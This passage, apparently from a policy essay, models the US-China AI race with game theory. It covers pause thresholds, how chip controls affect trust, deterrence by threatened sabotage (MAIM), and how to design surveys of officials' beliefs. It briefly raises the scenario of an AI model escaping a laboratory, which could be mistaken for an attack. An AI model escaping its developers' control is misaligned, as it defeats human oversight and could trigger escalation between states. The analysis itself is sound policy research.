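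Their argument depends more than they acknowledge on a country's choice influencing its opponent's. In one of their payoff tables, a country gets 3 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still as good as holding back if the opponent holds back, and better if the opponent races. If the country's choice had no effect on its opponent, it should hold back only if it was certain that the opponent would too.

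The simple race can include influence if each side is asked twice how much it trusts its rival to pause, once assuming that it publicly pauses itself and once assuming that it races. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will pause if A races. With D = 9 and p = 0.2, A should pause first if it thinks there is at least a 34% chance that B would then follow. At p = 0.05, where the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 75%. That is high but possible, so a measured belief could overturn the usual advice to race. A would have to believe that B is more worried than A is, because a rival that saw the danger as A does would take advantage of the pause.

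No published survey has asked officials for either number. The Soviets did not believe that the American biological weapons programme had ended, which is a reason not to assume that the first number is large.

### Export controls

Slowing the follower gives inspectors more time. In Gan's model, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and the rest from its own research. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the main example. An equilibrium analyst could reasonably conclude that chip controls help make a pause possible.

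The conclusion leaves out how chip controls affect the follower's trust. Suppose a Chinese official's trust in the United States would be 0.45 without the controls and 0.30 with them, and the official needs trust of at least 0.36 to comply at the start of Gan's pause. Without the controls, inspectors have too little time for any agreement to be possible. The controls make an agreement an equilibrium, but the official still races because trust is below 0.36. Offering to relax the controls as part of a deal might win back some trust, but it would also shorten the time inspectors have.

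Chinese state media's hostile response to Amodei's September essay suggests that the loss of trust could be real, but doesn't show how large it is. The gain in time may also be temporary. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* reports that Chinese technology companies still depend on certain advanced American chips, and that Beijing is focused on replacing them. A researcher could measure the loss of trust by asking Chinese respondents how likely the United States would be to keep to a pause with and without the present controls.

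### Threatened sabotage

All the policies so far require each side to think better of its rival or learn more about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes one that relies on fear. Its system, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could use covert tampering, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none makes the attempt, so no rival has to carry out the threat.

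In an equilibrium model, this is an attractive answer to the mistake at the start of the section, because A no longer has to believe that B is worried about AI, only that B is worried about being attacked.

But the would-be racer also has to believe the threat. Suppose a side with D = 9 and p = 0.05 would get +0.5 from racing alone, sabotage would leave it with −0.5, and an attack would succeed 70% of the time. If it is sure that its rival would attack, racing is worth −0.2, so it stays out. If it puts the chance of an attack at only 50%, racing is worth +0.15, so it races. If the rival's threat was sincere, the rival then attacks. In this example, the threat works only if the would-be racer puts the chance of an attack above 71%.

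Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. A survey would therefore need to cover beliefs about whether the rival would notice a project, whether it would attack, and whether the attack would work.

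Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come closest to the last of these. Of the 42 respondents who answered their cybersecurity section, 57% expected AI to help attackers more than defenders. But a state-backed AI project would be far better defended than an ordinary target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that strong cyber defences would push states towards physical strikes. They also expect sabotage to delay dangerous AI rather than prevent it, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without huge data centres.

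In the same survey, 54% said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% said it would reduce it. This is one reason to doubt that threats would keep the peace, though it isn't conclusive because the question didn't mention sabotage. Jervis (1988) describes how misperception could make such fears dangerous. Late in a deep conflict, leaders may come to see war as inevitable, and striking first as the only way to limit the damage. A government that thought its rival was about to attack its data centres might reason in the same way.

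Accidents add to the danger because a model that escapes from a laboratory could look like an attack. According to IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the United States and China have agreed to establish a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. A warning would help only if the other side believed it, so researchers could ask about that belief too.

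### When the survey becomes part of the game

Officials read surveys, so if researchers publish what each side expects, those expectations may change before anyone can use them. Officials who know this may also shape their answers accordingly. This is a good objection, but it applies to some questions much more than to others.

Published figures for trust are the least stable. With A's trust at 0.6 and B's at 0.3, each side would do the opposite of what the survey implied once it had read the other's answer, then switch back after a second survey, and so on. Answers to a conditional question don't have this problem. When both sides say they would pause if the other verifiably did, neither has a reason to change its answer after reading the other's. The same is true of risk estimates, unless one side learns something from the other's figure. So researchers could publish the conditional answers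 and the risk estimates, and keep the trust figures confidential or give them only to a mediator.

Sometimes a study is useful only if it is published. The two sides who each wrongly put the other at 0.05 can correct their mistake only if both learn the true estimates, so an accurate study that stayed confidential would change nothing.

Strategic answers are harder to deal with and limit what a survey can do, but the survey can still be useful. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is cautious, that cautious sides always pause, and that A should pause only if it puts that chance at 44% or more. If cautious officials always report their fears honestly and half of the bold ones pretend to share them, a worried answer raises A's estimate to 46%, so A should pause. If more than about 54% of bold officials would lie, a worried answer no longer raises the estimate enough. If all of them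 would, A learns nothing from the answer, and its estimate stays at 30% as long as it allows for the lying.

The direction of the bias also depends on the policy. An official who wants the rival to join a treaty to pause AI development has a reason to sound trusting and afraid of AI, so a survey on the treaty would tend to overstate goodwill. An official who relies on the threat of sabotage has a reason to sound ready to attack, so a survey on sabotage would tend to overstate resolve.

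Researchers can reduce the incentive to lie by ensuring that no single answer reveals anything. In one standard method, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose the question is whether their government would keep racing during a joint pause, and 65% say yes. About 50% would have said yes because of the coin. The other 15% came from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 30% of all respondents think their government would keep racing. Nobody, including the researcher, can tell which respondents they are. However, the estimate is less precise. With 100 respondents, the standard error is nearly 10 percentage points, about twice that of a direct question answered honestly. The method also protects individuals rather than governments, so a ministry could still get the result it wanted by telling all its staff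 what to say.
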